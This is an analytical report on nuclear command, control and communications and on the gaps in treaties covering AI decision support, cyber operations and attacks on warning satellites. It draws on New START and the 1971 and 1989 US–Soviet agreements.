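# The missing rules for AI, cyber operations and warning satellites in nuclear command

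## What nuclear command networks and warning satellites do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has such a network. These states have no shared rules on using artificial intelligence in their networks, launching cyberattacks on one another's networks, or attacking the satellites that watch for missile launches.

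The American network has the fullest public record. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sort them into four groups. Sensors detect launches. Command posts pull the information together and issue orders. The main ones are in the Pentagon and at the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. Aircraft stand ready to take over if an attack destroys both. Communication links run over telephone lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites. The fourth group is the weapons, on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

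Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a Russian network about as old and sprawling as the American one, and a simpler Chinese network with little Cold War hardware to replace. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable a country's whole network.

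### Always and never

American planners require two things of the network, which Cortino and Murphy call "always" and "never". When the president orders a launch, crews must always be able to carry it out, even if nuclear explosions have already wrecked part of the network. A weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. In *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, Hays and Mineiro (2024) call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

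The demands conflict, because every lock or code that prevents a wrongful launch can also fail or cause delay when the order is real. The firing procedure for US land-based missiles is a compromise between them. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, which launch once two of the crews turn their keys. This prevents a single rogue crew from launching, but still allows a launch if three crews refuse or are dead.

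### One missile, minute by minute

Early warning is the detection of a missile launch, first by satellites that sense the engine's heat and then by ground radars. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) reconstructed what would happen in the United States if Russia launched an intercontinental missile, which takes about half an hour to arrive. Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote from outside government, so the times he gives are informed estimates, and a real crisis could run differently.

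About one minute after launch, an infrared sensor on a satellite detects the missile's exhaust plume. The engine burns for only four to seven minutes, and after that the missile gives off far less heat. The satellite's data go immediately to STRATCOM, the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

The crews there have three jobs, which STRATCOM set out in a 2011 instruction. After the instruction was released, Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. The first job is detection, which means telling a real event from background noise such as solar glare or an aurora. The second is discrimination, which means working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. The third is notifying the command centres. By about minute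 four, on Blair's timeline, the crews must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile is heading for North America. NORAD's commander makes the formal judgement that North America is under attack.

If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president into an emergency conference between minutes four and nine. STRATCOM's commander then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, Massachusetts and California detect the missile in mid-flight only after that, between minutes 10 and 15, allowing the teams to confirm the attack. Radar works on different physics from an infrared sensor, so one fault or strange reflection is unlikely to produce a false reading in both. The US military calls this double check dual phenomenology.

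Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensors have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which the president has already heard the strike options before the radars report. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed a former STRATCOM commander, gives an account closer to Blair's, in which satellite data and other intelligence could be enough to prompt a call to the president, who might then order a launch before the radars report. The radars do provide a second check, but it may arrive while the president is already deciding what to do.

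The president has until about minute 17 to choose a response. A military aide carries a book of prepared strike plans, and planners can draw up a small new one if there is time. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent. After choosing, the president reads out a code as proof of identity, and the Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a launch order, which Knight-Boyle says is about 150 characters long. The order goes out by minute 20. Crews check its codes against their own and unlock the missiles by minute 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. US submarines begin firing at around minute 35 to 40. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

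Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. A separate Congressional Research Service briefing, on the authority to launch, reports estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The figures seem to differ mostly because each author assumes a different time for confirming that the attack is real. All of them assume a missile fired from Russian territory. One fired from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in half the time, before the president has finished deciding in Blair's timeline.

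### Launch on warning

The haste particularly serves launch on warning, which is the option of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The US version is called launch under attack. The rationale is that an adversary can target missiles in fixed silos in advance, so they must leave before the incoming warheads arrive or risk destruction. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US records, traces the idea through military documents. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 recommended firing on warning as the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos, and the option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

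A US president can launch promptly on warning of an attack but can also wait, since missiles on submarines might survive an attack on US territory and bombers can take off early in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over whether to keep the prompt option. Critics argue that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by mistake, and that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in today's conditions, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Their first argument is weakest in a severe crisis, when an all-out attack would seem plausible. A prompt launch depends on the quality of the warning, and the warning begins with a small number of satellites.

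### The American, Russian and Chinese warning satellites

The United States relies on the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Its first satellite went up in 2011 and its sixth and last in August 2022, according to Hays and Mineiro. They sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. Other sensors are in highly elliptical orbits, and some satellites from the 1970s-era Defense Support Program were still contributing in 2024.

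The replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is to have four geosynchronous satellites and two that cover the far north. In May 2026, Cortino and Murphy wrote that the first launch was due in 2026 and the northern pair in 2028. After that, the Pentagon wants more satellites in lower orbits, so that an attacker would have far more to destroy. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, called the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017.

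Russia's warning satellites are of a type named Tundra and belong to a system named EKS or Kupol. They follow highly elliptical orbits and can probably detect a launch against the bright background of the Earth, an ability known as look-down capability. How many still work is uncertain. The research website Russian strategic nuclear forces, in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three* (2025), infers their condition from orbital data, since a working satellite corrects its orbit from time to time and a dead one drifts. In March 2025 it counted three in operation out of six launched. By December, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good* (2025), the count had fallen to perhaps one. A post on 1 January 2026, listed in the site's *Blog archive*, is titled "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet", and the site's overview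 page, *Early warning*, says that four may have been working that month, including one that the March count had judged to be dead.

Public information therefore puts the number of satellites at the start of 2026 between one and four. Four could keep all likely launch areas in continuous view, while three give coverage that "may not be very reliable". Dependable detection would probably take all ten satellites Russia has planned.

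For China, the main public source is the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). China's warning satellites, called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS) or Huoyan-1, are in geosynchronous orbit. According to a summary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, China probably added two in 2024 and early 2025, and they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. A command centre could have the alert within three or four minutes. The Pentagon believes China is working towards its own form of launch on warning, called early warning counterstrike, and sees the loading of more than 100 missile silos as part of that effort. These are an adversary's estimates and warrant caution, especially the reported detection time.

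In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a missile at minute one of its thirty-minute flight, and radars detect it at minute 10 at the earliest. A state left with only radars would lose at least nine minutes of warning.

### Three separate gaps

Artificial intelligence concerns what a state does inside its own network, where software already provides decision support by filtering, summarising or recommending for a human who makes the decision. Saltini and colleagues list programs that assess threats from raw sensor data, track the readiness of forces, lay out options for commanders, and compose the launch message once a person has decided. The limit usually proposed is human control, meaning that people and not machines decide on nuclear use, but states have not agreed what it requires in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant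 general, considers a ban on automated launch authority the easy part. He sees a harder problem in AI used in intelligence and conventional systems outside NC3, because its output may shape what leaders believe without their knowing that a machine contributed to it.

A cyber operation is an action one state takes against another's network. Arie's *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems* reports that in the 1990s the US Navy found a weakness in the radio system that carries launch orders to its submarines, which could have let outsiders take over a transmitter in Maine. Arie knows of no successful intrusion into a nuclear weapon system. Older parts of NC3 were partly protected because they had no connection to the internet, but modernisation is eroding that protection. Isolation was never complete protection. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, is thought to have reached Iran's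 uranium centrifuges on a USB stick.

An anti-satellite weapon is any means built to damage, disable or destroy a satellite. Arie describes four kinds of attack. A missile or another spacecraft can strike the satellite, a laser or microwave beam can damage it from a distance, jamming or false signals can cut it off from the ground, and a cyber operation can target its data or the systems that manage it. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a missile test. Cyber operations against satellites overlap with those against NC3, but the gaps in the rules still need separate treatment. A ban on anti-satellite missiles would not stop hacking, and a promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would not protect the satellites or the network from attack.

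### Kinds of commitment, and two ways to write a rule

States that want to close such gaps can choose how tightly to bind themselves. A treaty is binding under international law, so a state that breaks one acts illegally even if enforcement is unlikely. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made one in a 2022 United Nations working paper, promising to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the text does not mention AI. A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave. It may rest on a text or only on long practice, and the best evidence for it is that states feel obliged to explain themselves when they depart from it.

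A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a duty to notify, reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The term covers any measure that does this, however binding it is, so a treaty can consist entirely of confidence-building measures. A no-attack pledge is a promise not to use specified means to attack a named class of systems, such as NC3 networks or warning satellites. It can also be more or less binding, since states could write it into a treaty or just announce it publicly.

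Whether a rule names a technology or an effect matters as much as its legal force. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it did not cover missiles of the same range on ships. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the same two states promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check that a treaty is being kept. This kind of promise, called a non-interference clause, does not list forbidden tools, so a laser developed after 1972 could breach it just as a missile could.

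A rule protecting warning satellites could forbid launching missiles at them, or forbid anything that stops them from working. A ban on missile launches is easier to check, since a launch is hard to hide, but it permits every other method of attack. A ban on disabling the satellites covers every method, including those not yet invented, but someone has to show that a satellite was disabled and who did it. This can be difficult because, as Arie notes, an operator who loses a signal often cannot tell deliberate jamming from ordinary interference.

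## New START: limits that depend on counting weapons

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, was the last treaty limiting the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It had no rules on AI or computer networks, but the two rivals could check each other's compliance, which makes it the natural model for limiting AI in nuclear command. It also had a clause protecting satellites, which expired with the treaty.

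### Three ceilings and how to count under them

New START limited each side to a combined total of 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, with at most 1,550 warheads on them. It also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A missile is deployed when it sits in a working launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, the limit of 800 was meant to prevent a "break out", in which one side stores spare launchers and suddenly brings them into service.

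New START counted each re-entry vehicle on a missile (the part that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere) as one warhead, even if the weapon inside was conventional. The 1991 START treaty had instead assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, whatever an individual missile carried. New START used a fixed number only for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the treaty neither tracked nor limited warheads once they were off their launchers, so those in storage did not count.

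New START let each side track the other's missiles from the factory onward. At least 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, its owner had to notify the other side, whose satellites could then watch for it. The missile became subject to the treaty when it left, and it could spend no more than 30 days in transit between sites. It counted as deployed once crews had loaded it into a silo, and the owner had five days to report the change for a shared database. If crews later took it out for maintenance, the missile and the silo both became non-deployed, and the owner had to report that too. The two governments had first filled the database by exchanging figures within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, and they sent most notices through dedicated offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

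Inspectors then checked the declarations. In Type One inspections, they visited missile, submarine and bomber bases, where they could count the re-entry vehicles on a deployed missile. If the host said an object on the missile was a decoy or ballast, they could use radiation detectors to confirm it was not nuclear. Type Two inspections covered non-deployed weapons and confirmed that the owner had converted or eliminated the weapons it had removed from the count. The sides also agreed to exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, for up to five launches a year. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) described the system as simpler and cheaper than its predecessor, and as the product of 15 years' experience with START.

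The ceilings applied to new models of missile and bomber, because the treaty's definitions also covered modernised replacements. New kinds of weapon were harder to limit. According to *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), the treaty did not cover weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half their flight, which leaves out most hypersonic gliders. It did cover Russia's Avangard glider, because an intercontinental missile carries it. Either side could raise other cases in a joint commission as a "new kind of strategic offensive arm", but the owner could keep deploying the weapon while the two sides argued.

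The narrow definitions therefore left gaps, although the treaty had a procedure for discussing them. Software was even further outside the treaty's limits, since either side could have rewritten all the software in its command network without changing any of the three totals. The closest thing to a relevant duty was in Article VIII, which required a state that judged its own actions might create an "ambiguous situation" to take steps such as giving advance information about changes in readiness. That duty did not depend on any particular technology, so it could have covered an automated change in readiness, but only if the state making the change judged that it might create such a situation.

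### The promise not to interfere with satellites

Inspections confirmed what each side had mostly learned already. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need through national technical means, chiefly satellites. Each side therefore needed some assurance that the other would not interfere with its satellites.

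That assurance goes back to 1972. Krepon, an arms control analyst writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its companion, the SALT I interim agreement on offensive missiles, were the first agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contained the non-interference clause and required each state to use its own technical means in keeping with international law. The 1991 START treaty had a similar clause, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Article X of New START repeated the promise in almost the same words as in 1972. The US government's analysis for the Senate interpreted it to mean that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere" with the other side's systems. On that reading, the promise ruled out shutting down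 a reconnaissance satellite with a cyber operation as well as destroying one with a missile.

The clause was much less clear about which satellites it protected, and it did not list any. Its stated purpose was to ensure verification of the treaty, and it covered means of verification "operating in accordance with this Article". A reconnaissance satellite that photographs missile bases plainly qualifies, but a warning satellite exists to detect an attack, which on a strict reading has nothing to do with verification.

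There is a reasonable case for a broader reading. An infrared satellite that can detect an attack can also detect a test launch, and in the Senate analysis, national technical means are systems that collect information "useful in verifying compliance". If a government uses warning data to monitor the other side's missile tests, it is using the satellite for verification. But to prove this in a dispute, the government might have to reveal what the satellite can detect and how analysts use the data. A 1971 agreement deals with warning systems directly, but it requires the two states to notify each other about interference rather than banning it.

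New START also bound only the United States and Russia. It did not bar China from interfering with their satellites, or bar them from interfering with China's.

### What ended in February 2026

New START was to last ten years, with an extension of up to five, and the United States and Russia used the full extension. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, so cooperation had broken down well before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As a result, Woolf (2026) writes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, neither country has any legally binding restriction on its nuclear forces. The treaty's ceilings, notification and data-exchange duties, inspection rights and joint commission all ended with it, as did its protection for satellites. Krepon had warned of that loss when critics wanted to shelve the treaty.

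Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Under the deal, the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later there was little sign of talks. Moscow had offered to keep observing the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In November, Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that the CSTO, a Russian-led alliance, regretted the failure of the offer. Sputnik is Russian state media and the complaint blames Washington, but Kommersant had given the same basic account of the offer.

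Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration puts no limit on any country's forces, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply. It does roughly what Woolf proposed in July, when she argued that nuclear-armed states could start rebuilding restraint by reissuing old statements about the dangers of nuclear competition.

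A three-country treaty would also be harder to negotiate. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China has little reason to accept a ceiling while its arsenal is so much smaller.

### Writing a ceiling for AI

If negotiators nevertheless tried to limit AI in nuclear command by copying New START, their central article might read, "Each Party shall deploy no more than 20 AI programs in its nuclear command network." The number is arbitrary, but the first problem is the unit being counted, "AI programs."

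A re-entry vehicle is a single object, but software can be divided in different ways. A warning system might use one program to filter infrared signals, track the missile and rank the threat, or a separate program for each job. An engineer could combine the three programs to get under the ceiling without removing any AI. The same program could also run on one computer or a hundred, and the negotiators would have to decide whether to count it once or a hundred times. They could assign each type of system a fixed number, as New START did with bombers. But a bomber stays recognisably the same type for decades, while an update can change what a program does without changing its name.

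The negotiators might count computers, since these are physical, but the count would not be useful because the same machine can plan deliveries of spare parts in the morning and assess missile threats in the afternoon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma, in which states want to restrain a military competition without giving up the valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

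Each side would also have to declare every program's location, task and current version, and report changes within five days. New START's notices helped because satellites could observe missiles leaving the factory, but they could not observe a program moving between buildings on a drive or over a cable. A program also takes very little time to install, which undermines the distinction between deployed and non-deployed systems. New START's ceiling of 800 guarded against a sudden expansion because launchers are large and slow to build, but nobody could put a similar ceiling on spare copies of a program.

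An inspector at a missile base could look at the front of a missile and count the warheads. In a command centre, the inspector would see racks of computers. The host might let the inspector compute a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the declared version. A match would show that this copy was the declared one, but not whether officers would use it in a crisis, whether another program was running elsewhere, or how the program behaves.

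Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see this as the main difference from nuclear verification. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. AI has no accepted equivalent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal parts to work out how it reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

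Negotiators could restrict functions instead of counting weapons, with a rule such as "No program may transmit a launch order that a person has not authorised." This would be closer to what people fear. Under New START, each side held exhibitions to show the other the features of a new type of weapon. A host could demonstrate its launch software in a similar way, which might help, but the inspectors would learn only how the software behaved that day, in a setting the host had chosen.

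### Transparency against security

Even with better tools, the host would still have reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that these reasons are the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring may expose secrets that help the other side win a war. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack it.

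They work this out in a model with two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches. With slightly simplified notation, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the largest reward that the watching state could offer for compliance and then withdraw, and τ is the chance that it detects a round of arming that has not yet succeeded. If τ is too low, the other state does better by cheating.

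Inspections raise τ, which helps, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's. If this shift is large enough, the watching state does better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned. Inspections therefore have to raise τ enough without giving the watching state a reason to break the agreement, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

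Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, and they accepted inspections only where the risk to their secrets seemed fairly low.

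New START worked partly because it limited the risk that inspections would reveal military secrets. Inspectors could count re-entry vehicles without learning how the weapons inside worked, and the treaty barred both sides from publishing the coordinates and site diagrams they exchanged. A command network is close to the worst case for this risk, because an inspector who understood how its software assessed missile threats would know how to deceive it, and one who learned how orders reached the crews would know where to cut the links. Vaynman and Volpe add that inspections expose more when a technology is more widely integrated into a state's armed forces and economy. AI is likely to spread through many military systems, so inspecting it should become riskier over time.

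New technology might make the inspectors' job easier too. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) considers whether advances such as AI will help states reach agreements. The difficulty, as the title suggests, is that better monitoring tools are also better for espionage.

The model fits some rules on AI better than others. It assumes that the state would want to arm without an agreement. A government that fears its own machine could start a war may not want to automate launch decisions. In that case G is small, the temptation disappears and the rule needs little or no inspection. This would explain why Shanahan considers a ban on automated launch authority the easy part. Decision support is more tempting, because software that identifies an attack a minute sooner gives a president another minute to think. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false accusation. This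 is doubtful for software, since an inspector could easily mistake an ordinary data filter for a forbidden program.

### Why states wait

Coe and Vaynman explain why an agreement may fail even when states want one. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil asks why states rarely try to control a technology before anyone has it. The usual answer is that nobody can foresee the harm. Canfil considers this incomplete because states have sometimes agreed to controls in advance.

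Canfil's explanation is secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs. The leader cannot tell how long its lead will last, and has little reason to bargain away an advantage that may be large. By the time it learns that others have nearly caught up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader ends up in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850.

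The argument applies well to nuclear command, because governments keep almost everything about it secret. Together with Vaynman and Volpe's point about integration, the argument suggests a problem of timing. Inspections would expose the least when AI has barely entered the network, but the leading state sees no need for limits then. By the time rivals have caught up and the leader wants limits, AI may be so deeply embedded that no one will allow an inspection.

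### Slow armies and rules about behaviour

Some researchers are more hopeful. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want limits agreed in advance, partly because AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can write regulations. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that fast-moving technology is an obstacle but thinks it is often overstated. It argues that nuclear risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which they must first fit into their training, doctrine and routine. An agreement reached now would therefore have years to shape how they use it. The centre also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, and diplomats can refer to those more easily than to a secret weapons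 programme.

The history of nuclear command gives some support to Perry World House's argument that adoption will be slow. The United States took eleven years to launch its six current infrared warning satellites. But software can spread faster than satellites, especially in the systems that worry Shanahan, which are intelligence and conventional systems outside the nuclear command network. The argument is probably right about the programs closest to a launch order, but it is less certain for those that shape what leaders believe. Slow adoption also gives negotiators more time, but it doesn't make software countable, so they still need something they can verify.

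Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits may be possible in specific cases. Péczeli would find those cases by restricting the most dangerous uses of the technologies rather than the technologies themselves. States could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command networks, or agree on a minimum distance between their satellites and another country's high-altitude ones. Such promises are quicker to negotiate than treaties and easier to adapt, but they are also easier to abandon, and most have no verification measures. Fujimoto and Benz likewise suspect that it may be too early for limits on AI, and point instead to confidence-building measures that would make military AI research more transparent.

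The case for regulating behaviour is strongest where outsiders can see it. A country that tracks objects in orbit can tell when another state's satellite has come too close, whatever equipment is on board. An intrusion into a command network is harder to detect and attribute, but the victim can at least examine its own network. Other states have no comparable way to check a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They cannot see whether an officer weighed a program's warning or simply accepted it, and the officer may not be sure either.

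## The 1971 accidents agreement: a duty to report interference with warning systems

Nuclear rivals can agree to tell each other when something has gone wrong, even without limits on weapons or inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did this on 30 September 1971, when they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the accidents agreement. It requires each side to report interference with its missile-warning systems but does not forbid such interference.

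The agreement came out of the same talks as the first limits on strategic weapons. An official narrative published by the Federation of American Scientists describes two working groups under the negotiating delegations, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two sides began far apart, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notifications. Moscow wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action if a third country attacked. Washington proposed a set of notifications, including one for interference with early-warning or command systems. The final text is closer to the American proposal, although it does not mention command systems.

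### What the articles require

Article 1 commits each country to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Under Article 2, each must notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

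Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". Both duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war".

Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other. Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", in which each country must make its actions harder to misread and may send or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent communication. The remaining articles provide for consultations and keep the agreement in force indefinitely.

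The agreement does not define interference or list the tools that might cause it. The duty applies once a country sees signs of interference, even if it doesn't know who is responsible. But each government decides for itself whether an event could lead to war, and nobody can inspect its records to check whether it decided honestly.

### Malware, a laser and a false alarm

Suppose American technicians find malicious software on a computer that passes satellite data to NORAD. If the program has been deleting or altering the data, that is interference in the ordinary sense of the word, even though nobody in 1971 was thinking about malware. If it has only been copying data, or has done nothing yet, the case is less clear, because neither stops the system from working. But the technicians may not be able to tell at first what the program is for, and code that could later cut the data feed is reasonably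 a "sign" of interference. The agreement is better read as requiring Washington to notify Moscow unless it can rule out that possibility.

The condition about war is a bigger obstacle. In calm times, one infected computer is unlikely to start a war, so the United States could keep silent without breaking the agreement. In a crisis, the same discovery might look like preparation for a first strike, and the duty would clearly apply. But the government would be least willing to comply then, because it would be telling its main suspect that it had found the program and that its warning data might be unreliable. If Russia had planted the program, that would not have broken Article 3. If the technicians had found the program in the links that carry launch orders, Article 3 might not apply, because those links are not obviously "related" to missile warning.

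Next, suppose a laser on the ground blinds an American warning satellite for ten minutes. This case is easier than it was under New START's non-interference clause, because Article 3 covers missile-warning satellites as well as radars. But it requires only a message. The United States would have to send that message to Moscow even if it suspected a Chinese laser, though the agreement would not require China to explain anything to anyone. The message could still be useful, since Russian officers might otherwise misunderstand why American forces had suddenly become more alert.

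The hardest case is a false alarm. An AI classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into categories such as "missile" and "background", might mistake sunlight on cloud for an intercontinental missile. Nobody has interfered with anything, so only the duty to report "unidentified objects" could apply. Read literally, Article 3 applies if the classifier reports an unknown object, but not if it reports a missile, because it has then identified the object, though wrongly. The false missile report is the more dangerous of the two. A government acting in good faith would probably ignore this distinction, or use Article 5 to ask Moscow for information.

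On Blair's timeline a president has about seven minutes to decide, and in that time officials would have to write a question, send it to the other government, receive an answer and decide whether to believe it. A government that had launched an attack would also deny it. The notice would be more useful after the alarm, when the other side might have seen bombers taking off and want to know why. Article 1 could help earlier, because a human check on the classifier's output is a safeguard against accidental use. But the article leaves each country to decide which safeguards it needs.

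In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their countries' warning systems, a plan better suited to false alarms. In 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Alberque and colleagues describe a center that would have operated around the clock, with a staff of 16 Americans and 19 Russians and another 62 Russians in support. The staff would first have exchanged data on launches of each other's intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and later added shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries. An officer who saw a launch on one country's system could have checked whether the other country's sensors had detected it too. Talks on carrying out the plan stalled in 2001 over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. They resumed under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated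 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

### The 1989 agreement on command networks

In June 1989, the heads of the two countries' armed forces signed a separate agreement in Moscow that also covers interference with command networks. The text, published in full in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit the operation" of the systems used to control forces. Because this defines interference by its effect, it covers malware as well as radio jamming.

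The 1989 agreement also requires each country to take the measures necessary to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command networks. If personnel detect interference and believe the other side's forces are causing it, they "may inform" those forces, which must quickly stop if they find they are responsible. The agreement's weakness is that this report is optional, whereas the 1971 agreement's is that it requires a report but provides no remedy.

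The 1989 agreement covers such interference only in peacetime, when the two countries' forces are operating "in proximity" to each other, and only if it could injure personnel or damage equipment. An annex lists radio frequencies for contact between ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, which indicates the kind of encounters the drafters had in mind. A hacker in Moscow who breaks into a computer in Omaha is not near American forces in this sense. A program that secretly reads launch orders would also fall outside the agreement, since it injures nobody and damages nothing. Even cutting a link to a missile base might do no physical harm.

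Satellites are another gap in the agreement. It has detailed rules on lasers, but it defines equipment as ships, aircraft and ground hardware and expressly excludes spacecraft, so blinding a warning satellite would not count as damage to equipment. Blinding one might still count as interference with a command network, but only if the satellite carried orders and the loss could harm people or equipment on Earth.

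Officials at the time read the agreement even more narrowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, they said it referred only to unintentional acts, which would exclude deliberate hacking. A lawyer could dispute that reading, because the text uses "unintentional" for forces that stray across a border and not for interference with networks.

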